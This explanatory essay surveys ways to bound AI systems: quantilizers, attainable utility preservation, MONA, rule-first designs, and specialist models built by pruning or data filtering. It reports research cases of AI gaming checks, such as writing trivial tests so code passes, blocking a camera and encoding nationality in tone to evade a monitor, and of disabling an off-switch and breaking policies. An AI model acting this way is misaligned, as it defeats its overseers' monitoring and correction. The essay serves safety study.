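Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits extreme choices directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, which is a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as the plans experienced dispatchers would make and how often they would make them. It ranks these actions by its own score, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability.

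When q is 1, the planner imitates the dispatchers. When q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what they would do. As q shrinks, the planner acts more like a maximiser.

The guarantee follows from how the probabilities change. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a. The quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so it never chooses any action with a probability above p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

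expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ_a (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

Nobody has to know what c is. The bound covers harms that the designers never thought of, provided that trusted people rarely cause them.

For example, suppose that one in 10,000 of the dispatchers' plans leads to a serious accident, and that the share of parcels delivered on time is spread evenly between 80 and 100 per cent across those plans. Suppose also that the planner can predict this share for each plan.

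| q | Average share of parcels on time | Chance of a serious accident per plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 99% | at most 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | at most 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 99.999% | no guarantee |

The worst case is when all the dangerous plans are also among the best-scoring ones, as when a driver saves time by speeding past a school. If danger is unrelated to the score, the accident rate stays at 1 in 10,000. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the move to q = 0.1. Lowering q further to 0.01 means another 0.9 per cent of the parcels arrive on time, but the worst-case accident rate becomes ten times higher.

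The same arithmetic also limits how often a quantilizer chooses exceptionally good plans. If only one dispatcher in a million would think of an excellent plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing it. The planner would therefore be a poor fit for a company that wants routes no dispatcher would find.

The bound also weakens over a series of choices. Suppose some disaster requires a particular odd decision on each of five days. If the planner samples afresh every morning with q = 0.1, it can multiply the probability of that sequence by 10 each day, or 100,000 over the week. Sampling one plan for the whole week would be better because it keeps the factor at 10, but the factors could still compound if the planner did this every week.

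The safety of this approach depends on the trusted distribution. Records of real dispatchers would be a reasonable source, but the planner would probably use a model that imitates them, which can produce plans no dispatcher would make. A plan that is harmless when one person uses it for forty vans may also be harmful when a program uses it for every van in the country.

A quantilizer limits information-seeking by the same factor as any other behaviour. When q is 0.1, if 2 per cent of the dispatchers' plans include a call to the port, at most 20 per cent of the planner's plans will. The planner won't start a large research project on labour disputes unless dispatchers sometimes do. This is the only proposal here with a proved limit on exploration outside the domain, though the limit is loose if dispatchers often seek outside information themselves.

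### Charging for side effects

Penalizing more specific side effects would also discourage extreme plans, but designers can't list them all. An impact penalty is meant to cover side effects in general. The naive version subtracts points for any difference between the world before the AI acts and the world afterward. Yudkowsky warned on Arbital that an AI designed this way might rearrange the whole universe to keep its measured impact low.

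Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured something else, namely how far an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could go on to collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, the "no-op":

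penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|.

The agent's reward is then its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty/scale. The scale is the sum of the Q_i for doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the planner has three auxiliary goals: full fuel tanks, an empty yard and accurate maps. If it does nothing, it could collect 10 points for each, so the scale is 30. Sending out the ordinary routes uses fuel and changes the values to 9, 10 and 10, a penalty of 1. Buying extra vans and servers changes them to 14, 3 and 15, a penalty of 4 + 7 + 5 = 16. If the ordinary routes earn 0.98, the purchases earn 0.999 and λ is 0.67, the totals are about 0.96 for the routes and 0.64 for the purchases, so the planner sends out the ordinary routes.

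The planner's penalty counts gains as much as losses. This uses the argument for instrumental convergence as a safeguard. If money and computers help with many goals, then acquiring them changes many of the Q_i at once and incurs a large penalty. Turner and colleagues give shutdown as a further reason to penalize gains. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being off, escaping would raise its ability to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would let it hide in the factory without penalty.

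The choice of baseline is important. An agent that compares everything with the starting state will penalize ordinary changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may undo its own work. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that collects a reward for saving a vase from disposal, then throws the vase away to return the world to the baseline. They chose to compare, at each step, acting now with not acting now. Because some effects take time to appear, their agent also used a model to look nine steps ahead.

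They tested the method in five small grid worlds, changing one design choice at a time.

| Situation | Side effect to avoid | Versions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| A crate blocks the way | Pushing it into a corner for good | No penalty |
| A person paces up and down | Bumping into the person | No penalty |
| The agent is about to be switched off | Disabling the switch | No penalty; starting-state baseline; penalty on losses only; no look-ahead |
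| A vase moves along a conveyor belt | Saving it and then putting it back | Never-acted baseline |
| A pallet moves towards a person | Blocking the pallet | Starting-state baseline |

The full version passed all five tests. To pass the off-switch test, the agent had to let itself be shut down before finishing its job. An earlier method, which penalised only the loss of reachable states, failed the off-switch and vase tests. The blocked pallet is a very small example of Yudkowsky's worry, because the agent interfered with the world to keep it the same.

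As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage the side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so that protecting some of them protects others that nobody specified. They also proved that the learning process settles on stable values, but this doesn't guarantee that the system will behave well.

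In these worlds, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer do anything for its auxiliary goals. Finishing therefore caused the largest possible loss of ability, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. Designers have to set λ low enough that the planner will deliver the parcels but high enough that it won't buy the port.

The method also needs a harmless way of doing nothing. It is fairly safe for the planner to print no routes for a day, but unsafe for a self-driving van to do nothing on a motorway. The formula also measures the planner's own abilities, so it might not count power that the planner gives to another program.

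It is less clear whether the penalty limits curiosity. In the grid worlds the agent could already observe its situation, so it never had the option of reading up on a subject. Learning about labour disputes makes a planner better able to pursue many goals, so it ought to count as a change, but it will only if the Q_i take account of what the planner knows. If a designer calculates them as if the planner already knew everything, reading will incur no penalty. Turner and colleagues speculate that where an agent can't see everything, a few auxiliary goals related to its task would be enough to make it cautious, but their tests did not cover this.

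*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the penalty to language-model agents, replacing the Q_i with scores from weaker overseers. In coding tasks and text games, the rate of violations stayed close to the target. This supports the general form of the penalty, but the agents' restraint comes partly from the overseers' judgement.

### Rewarding one step at a time

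Many undesirable plans do harm now for the sake of a benefit later. The planner might tell drivers on Monday to scan parcels before they set off, so that Tuesday's figures look better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Tuesday's points strengthen Monday's habit, because training aims at the sum of present and future rewards:

r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …

With γ at 0, only the present reward counts. This training is called myopic, and it gives a planner no incentive to prepare on Monday for Tuesday's score. The planner also has no incentive to refuel the vans overnight.

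Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") to keep the benefit of foresight without the incentive to scheme. The agent learns from its immediate reward plus a second reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. A dispatcher would give points for refuelling and none for early scanning. The planner can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that seem sensible to the dispatcher. What actually happens on Tuesday doesn't affect what it learns about Monday.

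Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its present situation, its immediate reward and the approval it receives, but not its later situations or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks of two steps each. In one, the model earned points for writing correct tests for a piece of software, and then for writing code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor code that passed. With MONA, the model earned fewer points but did better on separate tests it had not written.

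In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor deducted points for any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with identical figures, and the monitor rarely detected this. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and the switch had little effect on it.

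The monitor contributed little to this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality, yet the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. In general, though, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that training against a monitor could teach a system to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it.

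A third test used a grid world with more steps. The agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it saw a box go in. An agent trained with a long enough horizon blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both boxes into the hole. A myopic agent trained with accurate approval pushed in only one, as intended. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed at all, but Farquhar and colleagues still found a horizon at which it did the task without cheating.

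Approval must be based on a judgement of the plan rather than its results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers instead based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. A company that approved a system's Monday choices by checking Tuesday's figures would bring back the incentive it had tried to remove.

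MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. The coding model could still have written software that listed the expected answers, or tried to deceive the approver. Yudkowsky had raised this second objection to approval-based designs on Arbital, arguing that strong optimisation would find cases in which a person approves something extreme by mistake. His critic replied that a system which predicts people's instructions imperfectly will make harmless errors, since even a crude prediction would rule out orders that get the person killed. That seems right for a system that only predicts, but the risk is greater when a system chooses its proposals to win approval, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA leaves that incentive in place.

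MONA's reliance on an approver's judgment makes it safer but also reduces its performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An approver would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but offered it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer judge.

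MONA usefully limits exploration in a domain-restricted system. Learning today how the council issues permits mostly helps later, so training would encourage it only if the dispatcher thought it worthwhile. In the loan task, a model also learned not to pass on information that its job excluded. But MONA works by removing an incentive from training, and exploration may have another source. Rentschler and Roberts's agents kept exploring when only the present round counted. A planner built on a general-purpose model could likewise retain a habit of looking things up from its earlier training.

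### Putting the rules above the task

A designer can also state in writing that staying within bounds matters more than the job. Microsoft AI opened its draft rules for AI models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, to public consultation in September 2026. The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). A model that obeys the shutdown rule has to let people switch it off even when its job is unfinished.

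A delivery company could go further and tell its planner to leave any job undone rather than break a rule. If a route were blocked and there were no approved alternative, the planner would report that the parcels will be late. This instruction addresses the failure in the security incidents more directly than a smaller task would, since the models in those incidents already had small tasks.

The ranking can fail if the system is a maximiser. Suppose the planner compares plans first by the probability that they break no rule, and considers parcels only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, and a van that stays in the depot is slightly less likely to break a rule than one that leaves, so the planner would never deliver anything. It might even gather information and computers without end to become more certain that it had complied. A workable version would reject plans that the planner has good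 reason to think break a rule, then choose among the rest in the ordinary way. This applies satisficing only to the rules, so it would still allow an extreme plan that no rule mentions.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models provides no evidence that putting rules above the task works. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document on keeping humans in meaningful control, which Microsoft intends to guide its development of models in 2027 and beyond. In an interview that appears in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. A model trained on such a text may learn to put the rules first or learn only to behave well in situations that resemble its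 training.

Evidence from other models is mixed. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' study, agents sometimes broke policies they had opened, but the two worst offenders took far fewer shortcuts when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A task-directed system can report that it is stuck by asking its user a question before or during the job. The rule "fail rather than break bounds" is easier to follow if failure leads to a conversation with the dispatcher.

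A written ranking limits outside learning only if the rules specify which learning is out of bounds. The instruction "Stay within parcel delivery" leaves the planner to decide whether news of a port strike is part of the subject. Arbital lists a possible approach, which is to teach the system a deliberately narrow concept from examples. Given several burritos, the system should draw a simple boundary that includes them and as little else as possible, so that the next thing it makes is a burrito. A planner that treated its permitted sources this way would read traffic reports and street maps because its examples included them. It would not read port news until a dispatcher added it to the list, so some parcels would be late in the meantime.

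## Whether a specialist system can match a generalist in its own field

Limiting a system's goal doesn't limit its abilities. A company that didn't trust its planner to keep to a list of permitted sources could try to build one with no skill at anything except parcel delivery. This competence limit would hold whatever the planner's goal, because a system that can't write a persuasive letter can't talk the council into anything. How much the company gives up depends on how well the specialist does its job. If it routes vans as well as a planner built from a general-purpose model, the company loses nothing it needs. If it is much worse, a rival that uses the general model will probably take the company's customers.

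### The case for specialists

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats the tasks people want AI to do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, as services. In each service, a system receives a request, works on it with limited resources and delivers a result. No service needs every skill, so many bounded systems could together do everything people hope to get from one general agent. Other systems would develop new services on request. Drexler calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services. He sees no compelling practical reason to build a general agent that rewrites itself, since the services would already cover whatever it could do.

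He also expects the arrangement to be safer. Engineers can test each component separately, compare rival versions and have one system check another's work. A system whose task ends when it delivers its answer has little use for self-preservation or extra resources, however intelligent it is.

Drexler's specialists can still know a great deal. His main example is translation, a bounded task that ends when one text has been turned into another. A translator might do better if it understood psychology, history and chemistry, and he expects that training it for quality and efficiency would direct all this knowledge to translating. He would also let a chemistry module learn mathematics if that helped. He therefore limits each system's task without limiting what it knows. It is doubtful that a bounded task restricts what the knowledge can be used for. Predicting the next word of a text is also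 a bounded task, and training on it produced models that can give advice on almost anything.

Drexler conceded that the same services could help someone build a dangerous general agent, and thought somebody probably would unless others actively prevented it. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also wanted more research on whether many services working together could behave like one agent.

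In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue on performance grounds that researchers should stop treating general intelligence as their aim. They say even people lack it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, who loses to ordinary computer programs and seems good only because other people are worse. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no real brain has enough of these to handle more than a tiny share of possible problems.

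They give two reasons to expect specialists to outperform generalists. The first is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The second is negative transfer, in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the two share limited space in the model. They conclude that different AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

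The theorem is weaker support than it sounds. It covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. In Drexler's account of translation, for example, Google trained one model on 12 language pairs, with no more parameters than a model for a single pair, and it came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. Later, much larger multilingual systems did better than the earlier single-pair ones. Negative transfer does seem to hurt performance, but a bigger model can often make up for it.

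Goldfeder and colleagues would replace generality with adaptability, which they measure by how fast a system learns new tasks. Their proposed system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do. It would be specialised in the sense that it is good at only some things at any moment, but it would not be confined to a domain. A parcel planner this adaptable could quickly master contract law if someone gave it a law book.

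### A medical specialist with a general model inside

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says that Microsoft wants very advanced AI that concentrates on particular problems and has limited autonomy. He expects a series of specialised superintelligences to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a single unlimited one, but he offers no test of this. One of his three example applications, a companion that would help everyone to learn, work and feel supported, is also hard to call narrow.

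His best example is medical diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a test in which a doctor or an AI questions a simulated patient and orders medical tests, which add to the bill. MAI-DxO makes an existing general-purpose model work like a panel of doctors. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model alone was right 78.6 per cent of the time, at an estimated medical cost of $7,850. MAI-DxO was right 79.9 per cent of the time at a cost of $2,397, or 85.5 per cent at $7,184. Across models from several companies, MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

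Microsoft published another study in *Science* in October 2026. On difficult simulated cases, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for general doctors who had reference materials. The doctors worked alone, although specialists or teams would normally handle such cases. A Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Sizov, 2026), adds that much of the improvement in the study's data came from stronger underlying models. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Microsoft's panel procedure improved them further.

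MAI-DxO therefore applies a general model to a narrow task. The results are good evidence that a specialised procedure can improve a general model cheaply, but they don't show that a model with only medical skills could do as well. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes an advanced healthcare model that the company is creating with the Mayo Clinic, which might allow a closer comparison.

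### Pressure towards agency and breadth

Even a specialist system that performs well may not stay specialized. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool like Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one for a person to use or ignore. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would soon prefer AI that takes actions itself.

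Part of Gwern's argument is economic. A driver who asks for directions wants to reach the destination. The person who approves each step also becomes a bottleneck. If a dispatcher's approval takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast planner could only double the speed. The approval may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, as the programs improved, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

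Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which examples to study, how long to compute and what to look up can learn more from the same resources. A planner that can ask about the one road it is unsure of will learn the town faster than one that receives a fixed report on every road. Gwern adds a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose only to give answers. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses while exploring. In practice, a company might get better results from a reliable tool than from an agent that is still learning when not to act.

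A post called *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could propose becoming an agent. Suppose a company asks its AI planner for the best plan that uses only the company's own resources. Those resources include the planner itself, which is fast, capable and already paid for, so the best plan may be to put the planner in charge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that AI companies are already trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense.

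These arguments mainly concern how much authority a system has, and less how many subjects it covers. Stockfish chooses which lines of play to examine and needs no knowledge outside chess. Likewise, a company could let its planner send out vans without a dispatcher's approval and still give it no knowledge of tax law. The pressure towards breadth comes instead from some useful information lying outside the domain, such as news of the port strike, and from the many customers who would rather buy one system for routes, shifts and letters than three. Michaud and colleagues describe the convenience of using one general model for many applications as a strength of the current situation.

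Drexler expected the pressure to hand over control to vary with the decision. Where a fast reaction wins a market or a battle, he thought people would often do so despite the risks. He saw little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and need less speed, and where people can judge the advice before acting on it. By this reasoning, a delivery company would soon let its planner reroute a van in traffic but would still choose its own fuel supplier. Gwern is more pessimistic. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the change, but thinks the pressure will always be there. Suleyman acknowledges that Microsoft's own plan faces a related problem, because less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely.

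### When a narrow skill needs broader training

Competition matters less if narrow systems are better than general ones in their own fields. Michaud and colleagues tested whether a neural network can always learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone.

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task about odd and even numbers. The input was like a row of 64 switches, each randomly on or off. The network had to determine whether the number of switches on among a particular four was odd or even. It learned only from examples labeled with the right answer, which didn't identify the four switches. The researchers created four such tasks, each with its own four switches, and added four signals to indicate which tasks were active. In the composite task, all four signals were on, and the network had to determine whether the number of switches on among all 16 relevant ones was odd or even.

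The composite task is extremely hard to learn directly. Someone who has found 15 of the 16 switches still does no better than a coin toss, because the last one can reverse the answer. A network that improves by small steps therefore has almost no sign that it is getting closer. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four switches from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite task alone and 40 on an equal mixture of the composite task and the four small ones. After two billion examples, none of the networks trained on the composite task alone had learned it, while 27 of those trained on the mixture had. Those 27 typically needed no more than 200 million examples, only a fifth of which were of the composite task.

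The networks probably learned the four small answers first and then combined them, which is much easier than dealing with 16 switches at once. Networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) would have one for each stage. Consistent with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task much more slowly, and 19 of them succeeded, compared with 27 of those with two.

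Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show equally strong effects. Their result shows that a narrow skill can depend on wider training, but not how often. The wider training consisted of the parts of the target task, and nothing suggests that unrelated puzzles would have helped the networks as much. A designer who knew which simpler skills a job relied on could train a system in those and leave out the rest. This may be possible for choosing van routes, but nobody has a list of the skills needed to understand an e-mail from the council, so developers use a huge range of text instead.

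### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If some skills need broad training, a developer could provide it first and then remove the skills the specialist doesn't need. One way is pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network. Pruning would be easy if each skill occupied its own part of the network.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two composite tasks, then tried to keep one and delete the other. They removed the neurons, the network's basic units, that mattered least to the task they wanted to keep. Performance on that task soon dropped, though a little more training restored it. But the network could often recover some skill at the other task too, because the two tasks relied on some of the same neurons. How entangled the tasks were depended partly on the random numbers used to start training.

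The researchers got better results when, before pruning, they trained the network further on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty for every group of connections still in use. This pushed neurons that the task didn't need towards zero. The researchers could then delete more of the network, and its ability to do the unwanted task did not come back at any level of pruning.

They next compared ways to make small specialists for more natural tasks, such as recognising only the even digits in a well-known collection of handwritten numbers. They tried pruning a general network, training a small one from scratch, and distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Each specialist had to reach 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning needed less data than the other methods for a network of a given size, and only aggressive pruning consistently produced a network with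 fewer than 25 hidden neurons, from an original with 2,400.

Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama language model with about one billion parameters, then trained it briefly on the narrow task of predicting Python code. This took far less data than distillation or training from scratch needed to produce a model of the same size and quality. A general model was therefore the best starting point for a specialist, at least for someone who already had one.

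Deleting random parts of the model worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, once the model had received some further training. This suggests that the pruning had not found a separate Python skill. Michaud and colleagues also did not measure what the pruned digit and language models could still do outside their domains, so those models may not have been narrow, even though they were small and performed their tasks well.

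### Keeping half of a very large model

Some large models are divided into parts that can be pruned, or deleted, separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per mixture-of-experts layer. They gave it 25 problems from one field, kept the half of the experts that contributed most to its answers, and deleted the rest.

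The table shows the resulting scores, in per cent, on tests of competition mathematics, programming, science, medicine, finance and operating a computer.

| Field for which experts were kept | Maths | Coding | Science | Medicine | Finance | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Maths | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
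| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |

Each half-sized model nearly matched the full model in its own field, except the mathematics model, which scored slightly higher. This is the best evidence here that a specialist can equal the generalist it came from. The half-sized model also ran about three times as fast on the same amount of memory, and the company might want such a model for the savings alone.

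The method works much less well as a way to confine a system. The model pruned for coding still solved 38 per cent of the competition mathematics problems, and the one pruned for science kept most of its medical skill. Only computer use nearly disappeared, and only in two of the three cases. These scores come from models straight after pruning, so they don't show how much ability would return with further training.

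Removing more experts lowered scores even within the domain. With only a quarter of the experts left, the mathematics score was still 72.8 per cent, but the medical score of a model pruned for medicine fell from 92.7 to 26.6 per cent.

Dong and colleagues also tried the reverse, deleting only the experts that were prominent in one field and in neither of the other two they compared. Deleting the mathematics experts lowered the model's mathematics score from 77.1 to 67.3 per cent but hardly changed its coding and science scores. Deleting the science experts lowered its science score by 11.8 points. These experts clearly matter to their fields, but the model kept most of its ability without them. Dong and colleagues suggest that other experts, common to several fields, support reasoning in general.

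In this study, a model that kept a random half of its experts averaged 17.4 per cent across eight tests, compared with 66.6 per cent when the experts were chosen carefully and 67.2 per cent for the full model. This seems to conflict with the Python result, but Michaud and colleagues retrained their model after cutting it and Dong and colleagues did not. Further training can probably rebuild a skill from whatever is left, which helps developers make an efficient specialist but also makes it harder to remove other skills permanently.

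Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend on what a general model's intelligence consists of. If it consists of many separate skills, developers should be able to copy out the few they want. If it comes from one method of solving problems, a specialist as strong as the generalist may have to contain most of the generalist. The DeepSeek experiments suggest a mix, in which some parts serve one field and others serve many.

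### Where specialists succeed without broad training

Some specialist systems never needed a general model, including the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute AlphaFold's success to a design and training process made for that single task. Michaud and colleagues give self-driving cars as another example, but they ran no tests.

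In all three fields, the system receives its problem in a fixed form that contains most of what it needs. A chess position fits into a few numbers, a protein is a sequence of amino acids, and a car receives readings from its cameras and other sensors. Designers can also tell a good answer from a bad one without asking a general expert, because a game has a winner, laboratories have measured many protein shapes, and it is easy to see whether a car stays on the road. Finally, each field provides plenty of examples. A chess program can play against itself, and Drexler notes that the developers of self-driving cars can pool millions of miles of driving a day.

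A driving system can need knowledge that it wouldn't learn from any amount of ordinary traffic, such as what a handwritten detour sign or a police officer's gesture means. Medicine depends even more on outside knowledge, since patients describe their symptoms in their own words and the right question may concern their job, travel or pets. That may be why Microsoft built its diagnostic system around general models.

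Choosing tomorrow's routes for forty vans, one of the parcel planner's tasks, resembles chess, but reading the council's e-mails does not. Route planning involves addresses, journey times and a clear measure of success, and the company has years of records. Drexler would probably use one system to calculate routes and another to turn each e-mail into a list of closed roads. The company could train the route system from scratch on its own data. The e-mail system would almost certainly start as a general-purpose model, and it would retain everything else it had learned.

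## Removing knowledge of other domains

A company that builds its parcel planner from a general-purpose model could try to remove knowledge the planner doesn't need. It could remove only a subject that might be dangerous, such as breaking into computers, or it could keep parcel delivery and remove everything else. The subject a method tries to remove is called its forget domain, and the subject it tries to keep is called its retain domain.

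Removing one subject leaves a broad system, which would still know tax law and Roman history. Keeping only one subject comes closer to producing a specialist, but the company then has to specify everything the planner must know, including whatever it needs to understand the council's e-mails.

Developers can use data filtering, which leaves material on a subject out of the training data, or unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge or skills from a finished model. Unlearning costs far less than training a new model on filtered data, but the knowledge often comes back.

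### Filtering medicine word by word

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to know how well data filtering would keep a dangerous ability out of a model. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have such abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. The knowledge they tried to remove included symptoms, treatments, medical devices and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. They wanted the model to keep all other knowledge, and paid special attention to biology because it overlaps with medicine.

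Most filters remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words), so they had to find the medical tokens in an enormous body of text. They started with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2, a Google model. One language model described what each of the autoencoder's features responded to, and another picked out the medical features. Rathi and Radford discarded those with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

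This procedure took too much computation to run on all the training data, so Rathi and Radford ran it on a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

They used the labels in two ways. Masking let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. Removal replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never saw the original token.

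Filtering tokens wastes less text than filtering whole documents because medical content is scattered across documents about other things. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. If a news story about growing vegetables indoors mentions salmonella once, a document filter has to either keep the mention or discard the whole story. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. When they compared filters of varying strictness on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering removed less knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

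### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

The most striking number in the study is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, for a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained with token removal. It compares two amounts of computing:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered.

C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute that a model trained on all the data would need to predict medical text equally well. The filtered model was therefore about as good at predicting medical articles as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. This doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as long to restore the knowledge. The figure also seems to depend on extrapolation, since the study's models differed in training compute by a factor of only about 100.

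Document filtering gave about a 30-fold slowdown. Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster with size than filtered ones did. This is encouraging for developers, whose models are far larger than these. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

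Prediction scores can overstate how well a method works if it directly interferes with learning to predict, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on questions. On two sets of medical examination questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On open-ended questions from the public, models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. For example, when asked how adults usually get botulism, one of them answered that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media.

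Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, and neither kind of filtering noticeably affected other sciences or the humanities. Some loss in biology is hard to avoid, because any boundary between biology and medicine will put some useful text on the wrong side.

The botulism answer also shows that lacking knowledge of a subject doesn't stop a model from answering questions about it. A planner with no medical knowledge might still give a driver confident and dangerous advice about chest pain, so its developers would also need to train it to decline. Rathi and Radford found that token removal made this training more effective. After the same training in refusing medical questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model did, without starting to refuse ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests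 almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford attribute the advantage of token removal to how easily a model can learn to tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't.

Filtering also has to begin early. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40 per cent of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective. A company that buys a finished general-purpose model therefore can't use this method itself and depends on the developer to offer a filtered version.

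### Hazardous biology and the open-book problem

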